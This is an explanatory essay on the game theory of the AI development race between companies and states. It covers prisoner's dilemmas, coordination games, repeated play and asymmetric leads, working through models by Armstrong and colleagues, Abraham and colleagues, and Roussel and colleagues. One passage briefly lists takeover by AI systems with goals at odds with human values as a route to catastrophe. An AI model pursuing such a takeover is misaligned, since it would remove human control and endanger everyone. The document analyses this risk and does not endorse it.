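# Rising racing stakes and rising catastrophe stakes as AI grows more capable

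## What grows when AI grows: the prize, the cost of losing and the shared danger

Companies and governments compete to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them describe the competition as a race. The simplest version has two players, which could be companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, or states. When writers discuss states, they nearly always mean the United States and China. Each player has to decide how fast to develop systems that already improve every few months. A player that develops AI at full speed, and gives up safety work that would slow it down, is *racing*. A player that holds development to a speed that safety work can match is *pacing*, which can include stopping for a while.

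A more capable AI system is worth more to the player that gets it first, and it may leave the other player further behind. It can also do more damage if its developers lose control of it or someone misuses it, and that damage would reach both players. If the value of being first grows faster than the danger, the temptation to race gets stronger with each generation of systems. If the danger grows faster, two players who care only about themselves may eventually both prefer to hold back.

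In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Concern about catastrophe also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that each company may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

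### The three stakes

The *prize* is everything the winner gets by arriving first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The prize in that race includes influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage, all discounted to a present value.

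The loser's payoff, called the *second-mover payoff*, could be almost anything. Abraham and colleagues assume that it is positive, since a country that comes second can still adopt the technology once it exists. Some advocates of racing instead expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else, so that the loser "will be dominated at best". Lawfare reports this view but rejects the case for racing built on it. Second place also matters in negotiations. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that would keep it in second place permanently.

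The gap between these two payoffs, the *first-mover advantage*, gives a player a reason to race. Suppose the prize doubles from 10 to 20. If the second-mover payoff also rises, from 4 to 14, the gap stays at 6 and the reason to race is no stronger. If the second-mover payoff stays at 4, the gap grows to 16, and if it falls to −10, the gap grows to 30. So AI can become more valuable without winning becoming more important.

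The *shared catastrophe cost* is the loss that every player suffers if anyone builds a dangerous system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five routes to catastrophe: takeover by systems with goals at odds with human values, the use of an obedient system for world domination, preventive war by a state that fears losing, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. World domination fits awkwardly under a shared cost, because if the winner dominates the loser, only the loser suffers. That loss belongs in the second-mover payoff, and also counting it as a shared cost overstates how much the winner has to fear.

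Players have to weigh a possible catastrophe by its *expected cost*, which is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 10 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 both have an expected cost of 5. The two factors can change independently, since better safety work may lower the probability while greater capability raises the size of the loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately. It fixes the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent when the winner has raced and varies the size of the loss, including to values well above that of a safe victory. Abraham and colleagues combine the probability and size into a single number.

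The stakes also depend on one another. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh study, disaster hurts a company by ending its future profits, so anything that increases those profits also makes disaster costlier.

### Best replies and stable outcomes

Neither player can choose well without thinking about the other. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A player's *best reply* is the choice that earns it the most, given the other player's choice. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

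Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Whichever shop one friend goes to, the other does best to follow, so there are two equilibria. The theory identifies the outcomes that would last once reached, but doesn't predict which shop the friends will end up in.

A race for AI can have one or two such outcomes, depending on the stakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to set out the view they argue against. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

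| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is *dominant* for A because it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paced. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would pace.

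Whether greater danger ends the dilemma depends largely on which payoffs it lowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect severe risks. This makes the dilemma worse but doesn't remove it, because a player that races alone still gets 4. They then lower the payoff of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not achieve domination after all. A player that expects its rival to pace now gains nothing by racing, so mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium. But the equilibrium is fragile, because racing is as good as pacing if the rival paces and better if the rival races. A cautious player would therefore probably race anyway.

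The change is firmer if a single reckless developer is enough to endanger everybody. Take the original table and suppose that, as soon as either player races, both bear an additional expected cost of 2. Every cell except mutual pacing drops by that amount:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Pacing is now the best reply to pacing (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), while racing is still the best reply to racing (0 rather than −2). Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual pacing. This is a *coordination game*, also called a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone (retold in a 2026 Fortune commentary on US-China competition). Abraham and colleagues work out exactly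 when a race for AGI changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

In a stag hunt, players may race even when both would be happier if both paced. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to pace or race. Pacing then earns A an average of 0.5, and racing earns 1. The choice with the higher average at these even odds is *risk-dominant*, and here that is racing. A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would pace before pacing had the higher average. If the expected cost were 4 instead of 2, A would need only 40 per cent confidence, and pacing would be risk-dominant. Growing danger can therefore matter a good deal without changing the equilibria, because it changes how much each player must trust the other to pace.

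For restraint to be best whatever the rival does, the second racer has to make things worse. Suppose one racer brings an expected cost of 2, as before, but two racers bring a cost of 5:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

If B races, A now gets −2 by pacing and −3 by racing. Pacing is dominant, so mutual pacing is the only equilibrium and neither player needs assurance that the other will pace. Roussel and colleagues call this Safe Harmony.

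*Deadlock* is at the opposite extreme from harmony. Racing is dominant and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no agreement could make both better off. An example is a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe total 59 each, while two who are always unsafe total 68 each, multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk doesn't ruin them. The safe pair therefore does better once the chance of ruin passes about 13 per cent. The risk in that game falls on each player privately, but a race with shared risk can also look harmless to its players at every step and still be a dilemma as a whole.

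Writers disagree about which of these games the real race resembles. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. This is true unconditionally only if pacing is dominant; in a coordination game, it also requires each state to expect the other to join in. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states that condition explicitly, saying that restraint is rational when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

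Some accounts of the AI race call it a prisoner's dilemma but describe a coordination game. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma that assurance wouldn't help, because a player sure of its rival's restraint would still race. Companies that would slow down if they had the assurance are in a coordination game. Inspections that only reveal what a rival is doing can be enough to sustain mutual restraint in a coordination game, whereas a one-off prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

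### Levels, added risk and beliefs

The danger can grow faster than the prize and still be smaller than it. Suppose the first-mover advantage is worth 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the expected loss from catastrophe is 10 and doubles every year. After three years the prize is still larger, at 133 against 80, but after four the expected loss has overtaken it, at 160 against 146. A player deciding what to do today should compare the current levels, and use the growth rates to judge how that comparison will change. The fast growth in expected loss may also end, because the probability of catastrophe can't rise above one. Once it reaches one, the expected loss can grow only if the catastrophe would do more damage.

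People can similarly confuse the total risk of a race with the *added risk*, which is how much one player's own decision to race increases the chance of catastrophe. In the earlier coordination game, the harm occurs as soon as anyone races. If that harm rises from 2 to 200 and B is racing, A gets −200 by pacing and −198 by racing. Racing is still A's best reply, even though the harm is a hundred times greater, because A can't avoid any of it by pacing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that waiting doesn't protect the second mover if it faces the same probability of total loss whatever it does.

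Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this objection seriously, and they decline to say whether a player should race if its rival is *certain* to race no matter what. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one player's restraint makes the other less likely to. On that view, the risk a player adds by racing includes the risk from the rival it provokes, which could be most of the added risk. Amodei likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development has no fixed chance of disaster, since so much depends on how developers train, test and hold back their systems. That is a good reason to think developers can change the total risk between them, but a player deciding alone has to judge how much it can change that risk while the others race, which is harder.

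Players act on what they believe the stakes to be, as Roussel and colleagues point out, whereas the analysis so far assumes that they know the real stakes. Abraham and colleagues simplify by giving both countries the same information and the same view of benefits and risks. Without that simplification, a single mistaken player can be enough to start a race. Suppose the real payoffs are those of the coordination game, but B thinks the additional danger is imaginary. B then believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma, and races. A understands the danger, but its best reply is still to race. Even if both players judge the danger correctly, A may race because it suspects that B misjudges it. Racing also strengthens such suspicions, because a player that speeds up gives its rival a reason to think that holding back together was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that believing a race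 is inevitable could in this way bring it about.

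## The condition that separates racing from restraint

### Teams that choose how much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams that each pick a safety level anywhere from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability, which varies at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It would lose to a weaker team with a capability of 0.7 that cut its safety level to 0.3 and so scored 0.4, and the weaker team's AI would have a 70 per cent chance of causing disaster.

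A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, the highest value in the model, a rival's safe victory is total defeat, which is as bad as disaster. At any lower enmity, disaster is worse than a rival's safe victory.

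Because the scale always runs from disaster at 0 to victory at 1, enmity (*e*) measures more than hostility. It is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If victory is worth 10, second place 4 and disaster −20, enmity is 6/30, or 0.2. Lowering disaster to −50 reduces enmity to 0.1. If disaster stays at −20 but second place falls to −10, enmity rises to about 0.67. In this model, then, whether *e* rises or falls depends on which stake grows proportionally faster.

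The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1-in-*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it the same tiny amount divided by *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

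*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the three extra teams raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. A team in a crowded field is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own cuts, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. Halving enmity takes the two teams back to full safety.

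Knowing more can also make the teams less safe. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning at that level would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (a 0.5 chance of a safe AI, times the 0.4 that the leader's safe AI is worth to it), so it has no reason to overtake.

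Both results have exceptions. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams cut safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

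In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a state with a lower score can still win. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, learning that a rival is far ahead or far behind reduces risk more than learning that it is close raises it. One of their examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it can't show how often secrecy makes a race worse.

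### One inequality

The effect of a growing catastrophe is easier to see when the catastrophe has a symbol of its own. Abraham and colleagues give two countries a single choice between pacing and racing, which they make without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one country will develop AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that paces still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than a half. And if either country races, both pay an expected shared catastrophe cost, *c*, when AGI arrives. One country's expected payoffs are:

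| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country paces** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival paces, racing raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That extra chance is worth

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

which is the improvement in the odds multiplied by the first-mover advantage. But racing also brings on the catastrophe cost, so the country gains *g* − *c* overall. If the rival races, racing raises the country's chance from *x* to 0.5. This is worth *g* again, and now there is nothing to subtract, because both countries have to pay *c* whatever this one does.

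Racing is therefore dominant when *g* is greater than *c*. Both countries would be better off by *c* if both paced, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is greater than *g*, pacing is the best reply to pacing, and the countries are in a coordination game.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so that *g* is 20. A country's payoffs at three different catastrophe costs are:

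| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 | *c* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **It races alone** | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **It paces alone** | 30 | 10 | −10 |

When the catastrophe loss is 10, a country does better by racing alone than it does when both countries pace. When the loss is 30, racing alone no longer beats mutual pacing, but a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pace still prefers to race, because its average payoff is 40 from racing and 35 from pacing. When the loss is 50, pacing has the higher average payoff, at 25 compared with 20 for racing.

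The same comparison works for any numbers. A country that races gains *g* for certain and loses an additional *c* only if its rival would have paced. Pacing is therefore better when the probability that the rival paces is greater than *g*/*c*. If *c* is barely above *g*, a country has to be almost sure that its rival will pace. If *c* is exactly 2*g*, the required probability is one half, so restraint becomes risk-dominant only once *c* exceeds 2*g*. This test is stricter than the one that ends the prisoner's dilemma, and probably more useful for two countries that distrust each other.

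*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with data from a new one. People chose the cooperative option more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

If the rival is already racing, *c* does not affect the choice between racing and restraint, much as in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so racing remains the best reply however large *c* becomes. Growing danger can therefore make mutual restraint stable in this model, but mutual racing remains stable too.

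In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is already a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. In the terms above, they claim that *c* is greater than *g*. But a decisive advantage also increases *g*, so they need to show that the danger outweighs the advantage, not just that it is severe.

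The comparison also depends on what happens if both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI still arrives, more safely, and one country still comes second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence in that case and nothing changes. A lone racer then can't lose the race, so the loser's payoff has no effect on whether mutual restraint is stable. Stability depends only on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it is compared with how good winning is. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. The loser's payoff still affects how much the countries must trust each other, because a country that holds back while its rival races may lose.

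### The condition as both stakes grow

As AI improves, *g* and *c* both change, and the game may change with them. For example, if *g* starts at 20 and doubles every two years, while *c* starts at 10 and doubles every year, the countries are at first in a prisoner's dilemma. After two years both quantities reach 40 and the dilemma ends. After four years *c* is 160, twice *g* at 80, and from then on restraint is risk-dominant.

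Now let the prize grow faster. *g* again starts at 20 but doubles every year, while *c* starts at 30 and doubles every two years. Restraint is stable at the outset, although it requires each country to be at least two-thirds sure of the other. After about 14 months, *g* and *c* are both 45. Beyond that point racing is dominant, and a pacing agreement that both countries had been keeping out of self-interest would need something else to hold it together. In the table, "trust needed" is the probability of the rival pacing above which a country does better to pace:

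| Year | Danger grows faster: *g*, *c* | Trust needed | Prize grows faster: *g*, *c* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 10 | Racing dominant | 20, 30 | 67% |
| 1 | 28, 20 | Racing dominant | 40, 42 | 94% |
| 2 | 40, 40 | 100% (a tie) | 80, 60 | Racing dominant |
| 3 | 57, 80 | 71% | 160, 85 | Racing dominant |
| 4 | 80, 160 | 50% | 320, 120 | Racing dominant |

The starting values and growth rates are illustrative, and real stakes needn't grow at a steady rate. But the table shows how gradual the change is. In the second race, the agreement grows steadily more fragile for a year before it fails, as the trust required rises from 67 to 94 per cent. If both stakes doubled together, the ratio *g*/*c* and the trust required would stay the same, even though a catastrophe would do far more harm.

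Racing can raise a country's chance of being first by at most 0.5, so if it already raises it by 0.25, that part of *g* can at most double. Any further growth in *g* has to come from the other part, the first-mover advantage.

### Racing over many rounds

The table treats each year as a separate game, but countries can choose their speed again the next year. Abraham and colleagues therefore add rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability *q*. If it arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the payoffs above. If it doesn't, each country collects an interim return from its progress so far. That return is *P* if both paced, *R* if both raced, and *L* for a country that raced alone.

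In the simpler version, each country picks a speed at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives. If its rival paces, a country that races instead gains *g* − *c* when AGI arrives and *L* − *P* in each round when it doesn't. Mutual restraint is stable if

*q*(*g* − *c*) < (1 − *q*)(*P* − *L*).

When racing is tempting, as with *g* at 20 and *c* at 10, pacing must compensate with better interim returns. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, *P* must exceed *L* by just over 1. If the chance is 50 per cent, *P* must exceed *L* by more than 10. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets nearer. When *c* is greater than *g*, a nearer AGI makes restraint easier, because it brings the catastrophe cost closer and leaves fewer rounds in which a lone racer could benefit.

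Countries can also respond to what their rivals have done. Under a *grim trigger*, both pace until one of them races, after which both race for good. If there were a known last round, this wouldn't work in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody could punish a country for racing in the last round, so both would race then. That would leave nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. But nobody knows in which round AGI will arrive, so the threat can work. Restraint holds if

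*c* + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)(*P* − *R*) > *qg* + (1 − *q*)(*L* − *R*).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement. The country brings on the catastrophe cost, and its interim returns fall from *P* to *R* in all the rounds before AGI arrives, which number (1 − *q*)/*q* on average. The right side is what the country gains in the one round before its rival responds. It gets the advantage *g* if AGI arrives in that round, and a lone racer's interim return if AGI doesn't.

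If the interim returns are all equal, the condition simplifies to *c* > *qg*, which is much easier to meet than *c* > *g*. With *g* at 20 and *c* at 10, a one-off choice is a prisoner's dilemma, but a grim trigger sustains restraint in repeated play as long as *q*, the chance of AGI arriving in any round, is below 50 per cent. A cheat gains an advantage for only one round but incurs the catastrophe cost whenever AGI arrives. As AGI gets nearer, it is more likely to arrive in that one round, so the threat of later punishment weakens. As *q* approaches 1, the condition approaches *c* > *g*.

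A long wait for AGI can also work against restraint. If racing gave both countries better products and more revenue in the meantime, mutual racing would bring higher returns (*R*) than mutual pacing (*P*), and over a long enough wait the returns lost by pacing would outweigh the catastrophe cost. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root presents a series of US-China models in which repeated play makes competition worse, as do breakthrough weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation emerge only after Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

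Experiments give some support to the idea that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that when the chance of another round rises from about 10 to about 90 per cent, the share of people who start by cooperating rises from 49 to 62 per cent in their first repeated game and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. Countries racing to AGI get no practice games, so the smaller first-game effect is probably the better guide. Dal Bó and Fréchette also find that many people fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

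A grim trigger has a practical weakness as well, which is that a country can punish only the racing that it detects.

### Assumptions that could change

Several of the assumptions that Abraham and colleagues list as fixed affect *g*. Coming second might be better than coming first if the second country can learn from the leader's work. Racing might also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slow the racer down. If either effect alone were strong enough, *g* would be negative and pacing would be best whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues also combine the benefits of developing AGI with those of adopting it, although a country that cares mainly about adoption may lose little by coming second. They give both countries identical payoffs, but unequal rivals would each have their own condition to meet. Roussel and colleagues derive separate conditions for the leader and the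 follower.

Other assumptions concern *c*. Speed may have little to do with risk, in which case *c* would be small and would do little to restrain anyone. The danger may also depend on the size of the prize, so that *g* and *c* couldn't follow separate growth paths like those in the table. The most important assumption is probably that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer added more than *g* to the expected cost, pacing would become the best reply even to racing. Whether that is realistic depends partly on whether the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. If only the first system matters, as the LessWrong essay assumes, racing remains the best reply to racing unless catastrophe is certain.

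The remaining assumptions are that there are only two countries, that they agree about the risks, and that they choose at the same moment. The real race also includes companies and other states. If one country could instead visibly commit first to pacing, a coordination game would be much easier to solve, because the other country's best reply would be to pace as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other country would exploit that commitment.

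Finally, in the model, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and its chance of arriving is the same in every round. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the chance may instead rise as knowledge builds up. In the example with equal interim returns, restraint fails once the chance passes 50 per cent. If both countries could foresee exactly when that would happen, they would expect to race from then on anyway, so the grim trigger's threat of racing would deter neither of them in the round before. The agreement would then unravel back to the first round, as it does when both know which round will be the last.

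## When one side is ahead

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equally likely to be first if they move at the same speed. Usually, though, one country has more chips or better researchers, and it has less to gain from racing than the country behind it. Roussel and colleagues model that difference. In their model, two states compete for superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work), and each decides once whether to race or pause.

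### Four quantities and four thresholds

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's head start. Racing is equivalent to 0.15 of extra capability, so a laggard that races while the leader pauses can close a gap of that size. The *winner's advantage*, *W*, is the first-mover advantage as a share of the prize, so when *W* is 1 the winner takes the whole prize. The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1, so when *C* is 3 a catastrophe is a loss three times as large as the prize.

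The last quantity is *technological uncertainty*, σ. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it, so in practice σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. When σ is low, the stronger state almost always wins. Because one state always builds superintelligence, a mutual pause in this model doesn't prevent it, and the states still compete to build it at a safe speed.

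Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For the laggard, *Q* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, and for the leader it is the remainder. Let *k* = *e*^(0.15/σ), the factor by which racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause when

*C* > (*W*/0.15)(1 − 1/*k*)*Q* − 1,

and if the rival races, it does better to pause when

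*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15)(*k* − 1)*Q* − 1.

Each formula applies to both the leader and the laggard, which makes four thresholds.

In a winner-takes-all race between equals, with σ at 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Some of those wins are catastrophes, so its chance of a *safe* win rises by only 19.5 percentage points, while the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 12.3 per cent. The gain and the loss balance when *C* is about 1.6, so both states race below that value and a mutual pause is stable above it.

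If the rival is already racing, pausing lowers a state's chance of a safe win by about 24 percentage points. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 3 points, from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. *C* must therefore exceed about 8.9 for pausing to be best whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues' game has no such threshold, because a country that paces against a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger at all.

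When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a coordination game. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, states that a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative. This isn't quite right, because racing can have a negative expected payoff and still be better than pausing. When *C* is 5, a state whose rival races has an expected payoff of −0.33 if it also races and −0.43 if it pauses.

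### The leader comes round first

If one state has a lead of 0.1, it wins 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. By racing alone, the leader could raise its chance to 92 per cent, and the laggard could raise its chance from 27 to 62 per cent. The laggard has more to gain, so it takes a worse catastrophe to deter it from racing. The leader prefers a mutual pause to racing alone once *C* passes about 0.4, and the laggard only once *C* passes about 2.8. If the other side races, the leader pauses when *C* reaches 4.3 and the laggard when it reaches 13.4.

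These thresholds combine into four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table gives the values of *C* at which each occurs:

| Lead | Both race (Preemption) | Either both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
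| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

As the danger grows, the leader becomes willing to keep to a mutual pause before the laggard does. At a lead of 0.1, the leader would keep to one once *C* reaches 0.4, but the laggard wouldn't until *C* reaches 2.8. Between those values, the leader doesn't pause alone either, because it would probably be overtaken, so both go on racing. Salib describes much the same problem in expecting that China would refuse a deal that kept it in second place. Making second place more attractive would help. If it were worth half as much as winning, the laggard's threshold would fall from 2.8 to 0.9.

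A laggard can exploit the leader's caution only if the lead is above about 0.13. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *C* is 2. It is in the leader's interest to pause even though the laggard races, because the leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and its own AI will be safe. The pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both had raced.

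A lead raises the level of danger at which a mutual pause first becomes possible, but lowers the level at which one is the only stable outcome, from 8.9 between equals to 3.6 at a lead of 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant near parity, but by their formulas the range of *C* in which both sides must race is widest at a lead of about 0.13, where it extends up to 3.1.

How hostile the rivals are also affects what a laggard does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately adversarial doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Similarly, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, if the lead is 0.2 and the winner's advantage is halved, the laggard exploits a pause only while *C* is between about 0.2 and 1.3.

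Some experimental evidence suggests that people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. This result came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had found no effect of either the level of risk or the players' attitudes to risk. It is also fragile. When both players had just played safe, the effect of being ahead was barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounted for first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it didn't. A better predictor of unsafe play was whether the opponent had just played unsafe.

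### How much rests on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to turn out very badly. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. But the researchers were estimating the total risk, and the figure in the model should be only the risk that racing adds. If pausing also carries some risk, that added risk may be well under 15 percentage points.

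In the model, changing the risk a state takes also changes how much speed it gains. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 62 per cent of the time at 5 per cent risk and 95 per cent of the time at 30 per cent risk. The table shows the two thresholds for equal rivals, first with speed tied to risk and then with the speed gain held at its original level. In each pair, the first number is the value of *C* at which a mutual pause becomes stable, and the second is the value at which pausing is best whatever the rival does.

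| Risk from racing | Speed tied to risk | Speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9, 5.2 | 6.8, 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6, 8.9 | 1.6, 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6, 21.3 | 0.3, 3.1 |

If racing becomes riskier because states cut more corners to go faster, it becomes much harder to pause while a rival races. Both thresholds fall if the added risk comes from more dangerous systems instead. This second case is closer to what people usually mean when they say that AI is getting more dangerous, and it is more favorable to restraint than the original model suggests.

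The restriction to two options matters even more. Roussel and colleagues justify it by saying that governments either pause or don't, and they expect a third option, more safety without a halt, to be best only in a narrow zone. Their formulas suggest that adding this option would have a larger effect. With equal rivals again, σ at 0.1 and *C* at 2, a mutual pause is stable under the two-option model. But if a state could take a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, it would break the pause, because its payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.53. Its rival would then have a reason to reduce safety too. If both could choose any level of safety, each would end up taking a 40 per cent risk. Once *C* passed 4, both would choose full safety, and mutual racing would no longer be stable.

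So, at least between equals, the wide range in which the outcome depends on trust comes from allowing only two choices. That restriction may be realistic for a treaty that either permits or forbids a class of system, but it is less realistic for developers, who can shorten a test by a week.

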